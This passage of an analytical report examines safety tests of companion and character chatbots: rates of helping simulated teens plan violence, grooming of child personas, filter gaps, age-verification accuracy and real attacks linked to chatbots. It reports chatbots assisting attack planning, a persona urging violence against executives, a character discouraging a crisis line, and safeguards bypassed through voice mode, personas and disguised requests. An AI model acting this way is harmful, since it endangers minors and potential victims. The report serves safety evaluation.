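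Irish Examiner's *Happy (and safe) shooting!* reports that, on average, the chatbots assisted the user about 75% of the time and discouraged him in 12% of cases. The title comes from DeepSeek's farewell to a user who had asked about rifles. Perplexity assisted in every answer, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than not. My AI refused 54% of the time, according to Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post reproducing CCDH's key findings.

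Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its answers, or about 55. It refused 49, so it must sometimes have urged the boy to stop without clearly refusing him. Claude gave nearly two-thirds of the study's discouraging answers. The other nine chatbots together discouraged violence in about 5% of their answers.

Character.AI was among the eight chatbots that assisted in more than half of their answers, and it was the only one that openly encouraged violence. CCDH counted seven cases of encouragement, and Hart reports that Character.AI also helped with the planning in six of them. In at least one case, Character.AI seems to have been answering an opening question about bullies, which CCDH probably didn't score as a request for help. If each case is a separate conversation, Character.AI encouraged violence in seven of 36 conversations, or about one in five.

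The researchers were talking to a chatbot playing Gojo Satoru, a sorcerer from the Japanese series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. In one reply, it told a user who was angry with health insurers to find a chief executive and use a "technique", the series' word for a sorcerer's power. It suggested a real weapon if the user didn't have a technique. A notice about filtered content appeared only after this text, so the filter seems to have acted too late to keep the worst part off the screen. The reply also shows how easily a model playing a fantasy character can slip into advice about the real world.

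The study tested only one of Character.AI's millions of characters, Gojo. A gentler character might have done better, so the result can't be generalized to the whole platform.

It is less clear what age the researchers gave each service. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes two accounts for 13-year-olds, but the coverage has no breakdown by platform, and neither Claude nor Replika accepted users under 18 at the time. Fortune reported that Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s would take effect by 25 November, partway through the test period. The researchers may have reached Gojo before the ban, or afterwards, either through an account that the platform took for an adult's or because the ban failed to stop them. If the account was registered as an adult's, the result shows what a teenager could get by lying about their age, but it is no evidence about the safeguards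 on teen accounts.

### Fifty hours as five children

An earlier test of Character.AI leaves less doubt about age. ParentsTogether Action, a parents' group, ran it with the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, and reported the results in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and registered the accounts with those ages, except that they had to register 12-year-old Olivia as 13. They also told each character the child's age within the first five minutes.

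In about 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters, they logged 669 harmful interactions:

| Type of harm | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

That is about one harmful interaction every four and a half minutes, and one in the violence category about every half hour. But this category also includes encouragement to drink or try drugs, so violence towards other people came up less often than every half hour.

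The examples vary in seriousness. One character supported the idea of shooting up a factory in anger, which is alarming in any setting. Another, Zoro, a swordsman from the pirate series *One Piece*, agreed to run away to a pirate ship with 13-year-old Emma. When she asked how they would get money, he suggested odd jobs, then picking pockets, then robbing people with blades. Many adventure novels for 13-year-olds contain similar scenes. He also suggested staging a kidnapping to fool her parents, who tracked her phone. This is more worrying, because a child who really wanted to leave home might try it.

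The researchers counted every harmful reply as one interaction, however long it was, so a single scene that turned harmful early could add dozens to the total. The report doesn't give the number of harmless replies, so readers can't calculate what percentage of all replies the 669 harmful ones made up. The researchers chose popular characters, and after 15 minutes with each they continued with only the 26 that offered ideas of their own and asked questions. The researchers raised the sensitive topic in some chats, and the character did in others.

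Even the 50-hour total is approximate. Talking to 50 characters for 15 minutes each, then to 26 of them for 30 to 60 minutes each, would take between 25 and 39 hours, so the researchers presumably had more than one long conversation with some characters.

The test is still useful despite these limitations. The children had stated their ages both on the account and in the chat, and adult characters still pursued romances with them. The filters stopped some sexual messages, but they also stopped Emma from typing "13" when a character described as an autism therapist asked how old she was.

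### Common Sense Media's assessments

In Senate testimony, Torney (2025) described how Common Sense Media tests chatbots with a Stanford mental health laboratory, using accounts modelled on teenagers. The group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) rated Character.AI an "unacceptable" risk for children and teenagers. The group's review of Character.AI gives examples but no failure rates.

The assessment's findings on violence are more mixed than its rating. Most characters at first steered conversations about violence in a positive direction. One character, when asked what it would do with power over others, replied that it would protect everyone's rights. But when a tester asked whether murder was always bad, another character proposed killing a man called Geoffrey and asked for ideas on how to do it. The assessment doesn't report how many attempts it took to get such a reply.

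In one text chat, Character.AI's filter blocked a request for dangerous instructions, but the same character gave them when the tester switched to voice mode. Some testers found that voice conversations seemed to have none of the restrictions placed on teen accounts. This looks like a fault in how the company had connected its filters, and it was probably much easier to fix than a model's tendency to agree with its users.

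The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, published the group's newest assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, in October 2026. Its design is better because testers ran the same set of more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August, so they could see what the mode changed. Refusals of explicit sexual role-play held up, but some other protections got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary.

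OpenAI's rules for under-18s also forbid first-person violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. The assessment's summary doesn't give a result for that rule, although that result would be the most relevant to character platforms. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, but it gave ChatGPT its worst rating.

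### Later retests

Nobody seems to have repeated the CCDH and CNN scenarios on newer models. The closest test was by a journalist at Mother Jones (2026), who asked ChatGPT for help with rifle practice and then said the shooting would not be at a range. ChatGPT reminded the journalist about safety and the law, but it also compared gun makers after a mention of the Uvalde gunman. It evidently responded to some warning signs but not others. This was one person's conversation, with no count of successes and failures, so it can't show whether ChatGPT had improved on its 61%.

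CCDH has retested ChatGPT on other dangers, mainly self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In the first test in 2025, 43% of answers were harmful, and the share was 53% when CCDH put the same questions to the newer GPT-5, according to notes from a CCDH briefing in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026). A further CCDH test in November 2026 found 41%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The share rose to 82% when researchers disguised their requests, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) also reports. The questions may have changed between 2025 and 2026, so the 41% figure is much better evidence that the problem persists than that ChatGPT has improved since GPT-5.

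### What a simulated child can measure

The number of teenagers who get help with an attack depends on how many use a chatbot, what share of them ask for such help, and how often the chatbot gives it. These tests measure only how often the chatbot helps when asked. IBTimes UK cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers had used a chatbot and 28% did so every day. Nobody outside the companies knows what share ask for harmful content. Surely only a tiny share ask for help with a school shooting, though a rather larger share seek romance with an adult character. PBS noted of CCDH's first ChatGPT test that the stakes are high even if few users talk to the chatbot this way.

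A figure such as 75% is an estimate of behaviour in bad conditions that the testers chose. It doesn't measure the share of teenagers' chats that turn violent, or even the share of angry teenagers who would get help. A real boy might never ask the third question, or he might spend weeks trying, in his own slang and with a character he has grown attached to, and get further than the researchers did in four messages.

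If a safeguard depends on a user's history, a test with a new account will make it look weaker than it is for long-standing users. Common Sense Media's testers received parental alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and none on more than a dozen new accounts. The absence of such a safeguard in a user's first week is still a weakness, because a new user may already be in trouble.

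With only 72 answers from each chatbot, chance could explain why Claude refused 49 times and My AI 39. The uncertainty is larger still because the answers came in pairs from the same conversations. But chance can't explain the gap between Claude and Perplexity, which never refused.

A few conversations are enough to prove that a failure is possible. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a psychiatrist who posed as a desperate 14-year-old with ten chatbots. Several urged him to kill himself, and one suggested killing his parents too. An operator that claims its product is safe for teenagers needs to explain even one such reply, however rare such replies are.

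### The companies' replies

OpenAI called the CCDH and CNN methods "flawed and misleading", but the Irish Examiner quotes no detailed reasons. There are some fair objections to the study. Gizmodo found the results shocking but thought the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour. The study defined assistance broadly enough to include the location of a school, which anyone can look up, and it didn't measure whether the answers would have made an attack easier. CCDH is also a campaign group, and it uses the findings to collect signatures for its petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*.

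These objections weaken the headline figure more than the main finding. OpenAI's own rules require ChatGPT to refuse help with illegal acts, and they clearly apply when a user who has just expressed hatred of a group asks about weapons. All ten chatbots got the same scenarios, so if the questions had been unfair or the scoring too strict, Claude should have done nearly as badly as the rest.

OpenAI also said it had since updated its model to improve refusals and the detection of violent content. Google replied that the test used an older model that no longer powered Gemini, and that some of Gemini's answers had been appropriate. Microsoft pointed to new safety features in Copilot, and Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

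All of this may be true. Companies replace models so often that a study published three months after its tests will usually describe an old one. But a newer model isn't always safer, as the rise from 43% to 53% with GPT-5 shows. If Meta's quick fix stopped only the kinds of conversation in the report, it was too narrow, and if it worked generally, Meta could have made it before the researchers' tests. A retest with new scenarios would show whether the fix worked generally.

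Hart reports that Character.AI again cited its "prominent disclaimers". This was the weakest of the replies, because some of the violence its characters encouraged was against real people. A better answer would have been that the company had closed open-ended chat to under-18s by March 2026, though that would not have explained why Gojo encouraged violence. The company responded more concretely to ParentsTogether Action by removing the celebrity characters the group had named, but the model that produced their replies still generated replies for thousands of others.

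### What Claude's result means for character platforms

When the Dublin boy asked where to buy knives, Claude listed his earlier questions about revenge, school stabbings and a particular school, and told him, "I have serious concerns about your intentions." It then gave him crisis contacts. CCDH concluded that effective safeguards exist and that other companies choose not to use them. The first conclusion is right, at least for short conversations with these warning signs, because a model available in late 2025 could recognise the pattern most of the time. It probably did so without any special mode for teenagers, since Claude was a product for adults.

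Gizmodo describes Snapchat's My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, meaning that Snapchat supplied the instructions and settings while OpenAI supplied the model. My AI refused in 54% of its answers, while ChatGPT assisted in 61%. The two services may have used different versions of the model, but the gap suggests that an operator can make another company's model more cautious without training a new one. Most character platforms also build on other companies' models.

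Claude's score doesn't show how it would behave as Gojo, however, because the researchers tested it as an assistant with no persona, and personas tend to weaken a model's refusals. The study also seems to have included no harmless conversations for comparison, so the results don't show how many innocent stories Claude would have interrupted.

A good result on violence does not carry over to other risks. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) judged Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI all unsafe for supporting teenagers with mental health problems. CCDH wondered whether Claude would still do as well on violence, because Anthropic had rolled back a long-standing safety pledge after the tests. That pledge was about when the company would pause development, so the rollback is weak evidence about how Claude would now respond to the requests used in the tests.

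A character platform could still copy the most important part of Claude's behaviour with little harm to its stories. It could refuse to help find a real school while letting Gojo go on fighting curses in an invented one. To measure the effect on stories, a platform could give Claude Gojo's character definition, repeat the 18 scenarios, and mix in ordinary fan fiction about fights and school bullies. It could then count how many dangerous requests Claude still refused and how many harmless scenes it spoiled.

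## Teen versions, age checks and the exclusion of under-18s

To protect minors, Character.AI gave them a filtered version of the service in December 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped them from chatting freely with characters. Both measures work only if the company knows which users are under 18.

### The filtered version

Dupré recalls that Character.AI was very popular with children from its earliest days and that the company claimed it was safe from the age of 13. The company made its first big change about two months after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes how the company introduced a separate model for under-18s, built to avoid romantic or suggestive scenes. The company also applied stricter filters to what teenagers typed and limited their ability to edit a character's replies. If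 a chat touched on suicide or self-harm, a link to a crisis line appeared.

These changes mainly targeted sex and self-harm. The smaller catalogue and more cautious classifiers for teenagers could also reduce violent role-play, but training a model to avoid romance does not necessarily make it refuse to act out a stabbing. Still, the rule against romance may have affected characters modelled on killers more than any rule about violence did, because creators wrote many of them as boyfriends.

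The crisis link was a sensible addition, but a character can argue against using it. Shortly after Garcia sued, Dupré's team told a character called "Angel to Dead" that they wanted help from other people. The character replied as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a real crisis line.

Character.AI also began to notify users when they had spent an hour on the site. Teenagers could continue the role-play after the notice.

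Testers kept finding serious failures in 2025, including romances in ParentsTogether Action's test and voice chats that seemed to have no teen restrictions.

That autumn the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported the Epstein character and others. Gizmodo's *After suicides, lawsuits and a Jeffrey Epstein chatbot, Character.AI is banning kids* quotes the company's reply that it had removed some of the reported characters from "the under-18 experience" and others from the entire platform. This implies that minors had been able to reach at least some of them. A drawback of having two catalogues is that the company can answer a complaint by hiding a character from teenagers and leaving it up for adults.

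### What parents could see

In March 2025 the company added Parental Insights, a weekly email to a parent. It listed the teenager's average daily time on the platform, the characters they had talked to most and the time spent with each, but didn't include the conversations.

A mother might therefore learn that her daughter spent 40 minutes a day with Captain Tam, but not that he had been holding a knife to her throat in the role-play. A killer's full name on the list would alarm most parents, but "Texas School", the title of one of the massacre re-enactments, might be mistaken for homework.

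Leaving the conversations out of the reports was justified, since a teenager may have written about something that isn't safe to tell a parent. A warning about the type of content would have been a reasonable compromise. The bigger weakness was that the teenager had to enter the parent's email address, so parents received reports only if the teenager agreed.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers should promote parental controls and targeted safeguards. Ambrose considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective. Parental controls may well be better for families that use them, but Character.AI's version gave parents too little information to act on and did nothing for children whose parents were uninterested.

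### The ban on open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*.

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the chat itself is the problem, better filters won't solve it. In an interview with Mashable, reposted by ccstartup, chief executive Karandeep Anand cited OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable, and said that a backlash from users wouldn't change the decision. The company was facing several lawsuits at the time, so concern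 for teenagers was probably not its only motive.

The ban's one great advantage for violent role-play is that it removes minors' chats, so the operator no longer has to tell a pirate battle from a school shooting in a 14-year-old's conversation. The operator could also apply the ban to every account registered to a minor without any detection.

### Why fixed choices are easier to make safe

Teenagers kept access to other features, which eSafety lists as videos, stories and streams with characters. In a story with fixed choices, Tam demands his fare and the reader picks a button to pay, argue or jump overboard.

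If the story had ten such decisions and every choice led to a new scene, there would be 3^10, or 59,049, endings, which is far too many to check. Writers of branching stories avoid this by letting the branches rejoin. With three versions of each of ten scenes, a reviewer has 30 scenes to read, which takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. Nobody could do the same for a free chat, because the user can type anything at every turn.

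Fixed choices also limit users to options the writer included, so they can't push the story somewhere worse the way the simulated user did in the *CompanionSafe* tests.

Much of this advantage disappears if a model writes each scene after the user has chosen, because no reviewer can read it beforehand. If users can type their own premise, they are again writing free text at the most important point in the story. Re-enacting a real massacre would be just as cruel to the victims' families if users chose from set options instead of typing.

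Internet Matters, a British charity that advises parents on online safety, found that under-18s could no longer chat with characters of Epstein and his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell but could still read the characters' opening messages, some of which contained disturbing scenarios. This is a serious flaw for re-enactments, because creators often use the opening message to set the scene and name the victims. The platform could easily fix this by hiding such pages from minors.

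The change also has drawbacks for teenagers. Even Common Sense Media thought Character.AI's role-plays and shared story-writing could stimulate the imagination, and choosing between three buttons leaves much less room for that. A frightened reader also can't write that the story is about her own home.

### From a birth date to an identity document

Until 2025, Character.AI mostly relied on the birth dates that users entered. A study published by Georgetown's law school, *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), lists this method first among the ways Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI can learn that a user is a minor. The method is free and identifies every child who enters their real birth date.

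The ban probably made these birth dates less reliable. Under the old rules, a 15-year-old who gave her real age got a more cautious version of Tam. Now she can't talk to him at all, so she has a much stronger reason to lie about her age.

The next check is a model that estimates age from behaviour. It uses the type of characters a person chats with, along with other information from the site and third parties, according to a report by The Verge copied in techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. The company planned to run it on new and existing accounts. Futurism's *Scratch That* adds that the model analyses users' chats and connected accounts.

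A user's choice of characters is probably informative about age on average but misleading for some people. The model could mistake a teacher who writes school comedies for a pupil, or a 15-year-old who prefers serial killers to cartoon heroes for an adult. In the second case, it would miss some of the teenagers this report is most concerned with.

A user whom the model places under 18 can appeal. PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025) reports that the user first takes a selfie, and software estimates an age from the face. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, asks for an official document only if that fails. According to PiunikaWeb, Persona deletes the document after a week and Character.AI never sees it.

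Most adults never have to take the selfie check because the behavioural model has already classified them as adults. Any minor the model misclassifies as an adult also skips the check.

### How well software can judge a 17-year-old's face

The best independent figures on the accuracy of age-estimation software come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the software on photographs of people whose ages are on record. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, with results updated to August 2025) reports that the average error for people aged 18 to 24 in photographs from immigration offices ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

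An error of two years is a good result when estimating a stranger's age, but it is enough to mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. Many shops that sell alcohol deal with the same problem by asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. Software can apply the same rule, which NIST calls "Challenge-25". Anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more passes, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way.

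Even with this margin, some minors pass. The best algorithm classified 1.9% of 17-year-olds as 25 or older, and the worst classified 52% that way. Younger children are easier to recognise, and the range for 14-year-olds was 0.1% to 25%.

The margin mainly burdens young adults. In the 2024 edition of the tests, Hanaoka and colleagues calculated that Challenge-25 would send 8% to 12% of adults to a second check, depending on the algorithm. But they assumed that adults were spread evenly between 18 and 71, and Character.AI's users are much younger. With the algorithm that was best at stopping 17-year-olds, only 3% of 18-year-olds and 10% of 20-year-olds passed. The rest would have to produce a document.

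Errors also depend on the person photographed and the quality of the picture. An early algorithm from Yoti, a British company, classified 19% of 17-year-old women born in Eastern Europe as 25 or older, but only 0.3% of men of the same age and origin. A Jumio algorithm's average error rose from 3.4 years on the office photographs to 5.6 years on webcam pictures of travellers, which are probably closer to selfies taken at home.

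The most accurate age-estimation algorithms have improved slowly. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives 1.7% as the lowest Challenge-25 error in May 2026, with a margin of one percentage point, so it isn't clearly better than the earlier 1.9%. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, explains that no single product is best for every buyer because the rankings change with the ages, groups, image resolution and threshold that matter to them.

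No algorithm in NIST's August 2025 tables is listed under Persona's name, so the figures give a range for the technology rather than the accuracy of Character.AI's own check. The threshold Persona applies to Character.AI's users is also unclear. NIST left out disguises and make-up, which could raise the real error rate.

### A million users

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors, and its behavioural model correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults. It misses the other 10,000 minors, who can keep chatting.

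The operator can make the model stricter or more lenient. The other two rows in this table use equally hypothetical rates:

| Age model | Minors still chatting | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of minors, flags 2% of adults | 20,000 | 18,000 | 18% |
| Catches 90% of minors, flags 5% of adults | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Catches 95% of minors, flags 15% of adults | 5,000 | 135,000 | 59% |

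Moving from the middle row to the last stops 5,000 more minors and inconveniences 90,000 more adults, or 18 adults for each minor.

Errors in the selfie check account for a small share of the minors who get through. Suppose all 90,000 flagged minors claim to be adults, and the software wrongly passes 2% of them, about the best rate NIST found for 17-year-olds. That lets 1,800 back in. The other 10,000 never had to take a selfie, so a perfect face check would cut the number who get through by only about 15%, from 11,800 to 10,000.

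Checking every user's face would catch most of those 10,000. At the same 2% rate, only about 2,000 of the 100,000 minors would get through. But 900,000 adults would also have to show their faces to a camera. If half of the users were 24 or younger, as traffic estimates suggest for Character.AI, about 400,000 would be adults aged 18 to 24, and most of these would probably need to show an identity document as well.

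With 20 million users, the error rates in the first example would let 200,000 minors keep chatting and flag 900,000 adults as minors. Character.AI doesn't seem to have published its error rates, and without them nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table is closest to its actual performance.

### What the ban costs

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, told Nolan that the ban was a "good first step". But she complained that the company hadn't explained how it would check ages while protecting privacy.

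The document check carries the obvious risk, because stored documents can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. Deleting documents after a week, as Persona does for Character.AI, limits how much a thief can take. A better design exists for the selfie check. Discord says in its *Age Assurance Update FAQ* that its face estimation runs entirely on the user's device and that it receives only the user's age group.

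The behavioural model is less visible and may be the greater intrusion. To find minors, the company analyses everyone's conversations, including those of adults who never learn that software has assessed their age. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that users' chats came up for auction in the company's bankruptcy, which showed that such records are valuable.

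Character.AI also flagged some adults. RoboRhythms' *Character AI age assurance pop up appears even when you are over 18*, a user guide and not a strong source, describes adults who received the notice before the button for proving their age appeared in their settings, and says most of them could still chat while they waited. If so, the company was probably just as lenient with flagged minors during the rollout.

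Jain also worried about teenagers who had grown attached to a character and would suddenly lose it. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the danger of self-harm was serious enough to ask the state for a public service announcement. The company replied that it was phasing the change in carefully, with shrinking daily limits and lists of other forums and mental health resources. The process took 27 days, a short time to end something a teenager may have relied on every night for a year. No study seems to have followed these teenagers afterwards, so it isn't known how many came to harm or how many were glad to stop.

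Teenagers excluded from Character.AI could also move to a platform whose characters give harmful replies more often. Demand is large. In a Common Sense Media survey cited by K-12 Dive, one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social purposes, including role-play. If a rival's characters produce violent or otherwise harmful replies twice as often as Character.AI's, the ban reduces teenagers' total exposure only when less than half of their former chat time moves there. A factor of two is quite possible, since Wei and colleagues found about that much difference between the safest platform and the worst. How much time moved is unknown.

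One company's ban on under-18s protects fewer children if they can move to a site that only asks them to tick a box. This is the best argument for making every service check ages, as Koh (2026) urges in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, published in Singapore's Straits Times.

### Whether minors still get in

Nobody seems to have measured what share of Character.AI's minors still chat despite the ban. The available evidence is indirect and suggests that the ban was incomplete at the start.

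According to PiunikaWeb, the age checks were live only in the United States on the day of the deadline and were still being rolled out there. Users in Brazil, New Zealand and Canada reported no interruptions, though some of them were surely adults who would have noticed no change. A 15-year-old in Toronto who had registered as an adult probably faced no new obstacle that day, but the company may have removed chat from registered minors in every country.

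The slow rollout could explain how the researchers for CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate reached Gojo after the deadline. If the age model wasn't yet running in Ireland, an account there with a false birth date could have kept chatting with the character.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that any sale must address child safety and age checks. Their notice reserves the states' right to object but includes no data on how well the age checks work.

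The company could easily get a good estimate of how many minors its model has cleared as adults. It could randomly select a few thousand of the cleared accounts and offer their owners a free subscription for verifying their ages through Persona. Minors would be less likely to respond, so this would give only a minimum, but no one has even that figure now.

### What other companies do

Replika and Claude officially admit only adults, so neither offers a teen version. This exclusion is only as effective as the age check, because a minor who gets past the check receives the adult product.

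Nolan reports that in October 2025 Meta announced tools that would let parents block all of its AI characters, block particular ones, or see summaries of the topics their teenagers discussed. Parents would learn more from these summaries than from Character.AI's weekly email. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

In August 2026 Meta also agreed to wide-ranging changes for minors on Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram and Facebook*). The legal settlement covers age assurance in more detail than any other measure, according to *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (Tribune Chronicle, 2026).

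OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but filters the content they receive. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company began rolling out its teen version on 18 August 2026 and tries to enrol young users automatically. Koh says the teen version should filter out content that promotes violence, among other things.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals its model uses, such as how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and the user's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model's estimate can override the stated age. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can verify their age through Persona, which Character.AI also uses.

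Parents can link their accounts to a teenager's and receive warnings, but the warnings are unreliable. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports a small test with deliberately high-risk conversations in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning.

One practical advantage of OpenAI's approach is that an adult whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as a teenager can still use a more cautious version of the chatbot and fix the mistake later. The same error on Character.AI removes the main feature the adult came for. OpenAI can therefore more easily adopt a stricter age model, like the one in the last row of the table, while Character.AI has a commercial reason to prefer the one in the first row, which lets more minors through.

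A character platform could use both methods. Accounts registered to minors would get only fixed stories. Accounts that the age-prediction model flags as possibly belonging to minors would keep open-ended chat, but with the cautious chat model and a small catalogue of characters that a person had approved, until their owners proved their age. Adults flagged by mistake could still chat with the approved characters, and a 15-year-old who gave a false birth date would have a much harder time finding a killer character.

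## Real violence linked to chatbots, and reports to the police

Keeping teenagers away from characters modelled on killers matters more if violent role-play can lead to real violence. There seems to be no public case of an attacker preparing with a character on Character.AI or a similar platform, although the extremism researcher Matt Kriner says would-be attackers have talked to chatbot versions of the Columbine killers. The closest well-documented case involves an adult and a companion chatbot.

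### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail told him he was there to kill the Queen. After joining Replika on 2 December, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, over 200 a day, with Sarai, a girlfriend he had created on the app, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

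Chail had been planning the attack since long before he created Sarai. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, and that he applied for police and army jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, three weeks before he created Sarai. This purchase is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' claim, reported by Gizmodo, that he decided to act only after confiding in her.

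Sarai did encourage Chail. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. Two days later it told him it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death. It had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail later told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of it, and Hilliard accepted that account. The agreeable chatbot had both supported the plan and given him a reason to abandon it, and luck largely determined which he remembered.

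The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's diagnosis but largely agreed about Sarai's effect on him. One who treated him thought that his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's expert didn't think he was psychotic, but thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard concluded that by Christmas Chail was psychotic and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app, but that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years, starting in a secure hospital. Hilliard had to decide how responsible Chail was, and made no finding on how much Sarai had influenced him.

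Such a conversation would also be hard to moderate. Chail described himself to Sarai as a "sad, pathetic, murderous Sikh Sith assassin who wants to die" (the Sith are villains in *Star Wars*). A moderator who read that line on a character platform would probably have taken it for role-play.

### Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University

In two later mass shootings, the people accused had used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant.

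On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. That September, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were her conversations with ChatGPT, without describing its sources. According to The Canadian Press's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the Mother Jones article portrays ChatGPT as vividly describing a classroom attack and suggesting that she present violent scenarios as fiction.

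CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports a similar allegation in court documents filed on 8 December, that the shooter had played out the school attack with ChatGPT dozens of times. The public may soon be able to check such claims, since Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that OpenAI has failed to keep the conversations from the public.

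In the other shooting, at Florida State University in April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that the evidence includes more than 200 AI messages. Florida's attorney general says Ikner asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus. Mother Jones (2026), citing a local television station, adds that he had written about suicide and asked what happens to school shooters in court. About three minutes before the first shots, ChatGPT answered a question about how to operate his gun. OpenAI replied that the chatbot gave factual answers available from many public sources and didn't encourage anything illegal.

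Neither case involved a character that another user had written. Ikner's questions, as the attorney general describes them, resembled search engine queries, with no scene or persona. Van Rootselaar's use was much closer to role-play, if the court documents are right. But she was talking to ChatGPT, not to a character based on a Columbine gunman who said he loved her, so her case provides little evidence about how such a character affects a user.

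Both were also adults. The clearest case involving a minor is in Finland, where a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025. According to court documents cited by Mother Jones, he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, again as an assistant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) notes that Character.AI itself faces claims that it encouraged teenagers towards violence against their families, including a Texas lawsuit over a chatbot that discussed killing parents.

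### What is known about cause

Violent video games are the best-studied comparison to violent chatbot role-play. In 2020 the American Psychological Association reaffirmed a small link between violent games and minor aggression, such as shouting and pushing, but found too little evidence to connect the games with serious violence. Millions of people also watch killings in films without imitating them. This is good evidence that violent fiction is harmless for nearly everyone. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that agrees with a particular user's grievance, since no film does that.

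Imitation of real attackers is more worrying. Researchers still disagree about whether one mass shooting makes another more likely in the following weeks, but it is well documented that attackers have copied famous killers years later, above all the Columbine gunmen. Characters modelled on those killers could contribute to such imitation, while Captain Tam could not.

Threat assessors look for warning behaviours such as fixation on a person or grievance, identification with earlier attackers, and "leakage" (revealing a violent intention to others). The US Secret Service studied 41 attacks on American schools and found that every attacker had shown concerning behaviour beforehand and most had communicated an intention to attack. This doesn't mean that most people who show such behaviour will attack. Thousands of people in killer fandoms identify with murderers to some degree, and almost none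 of them hurt anyone.

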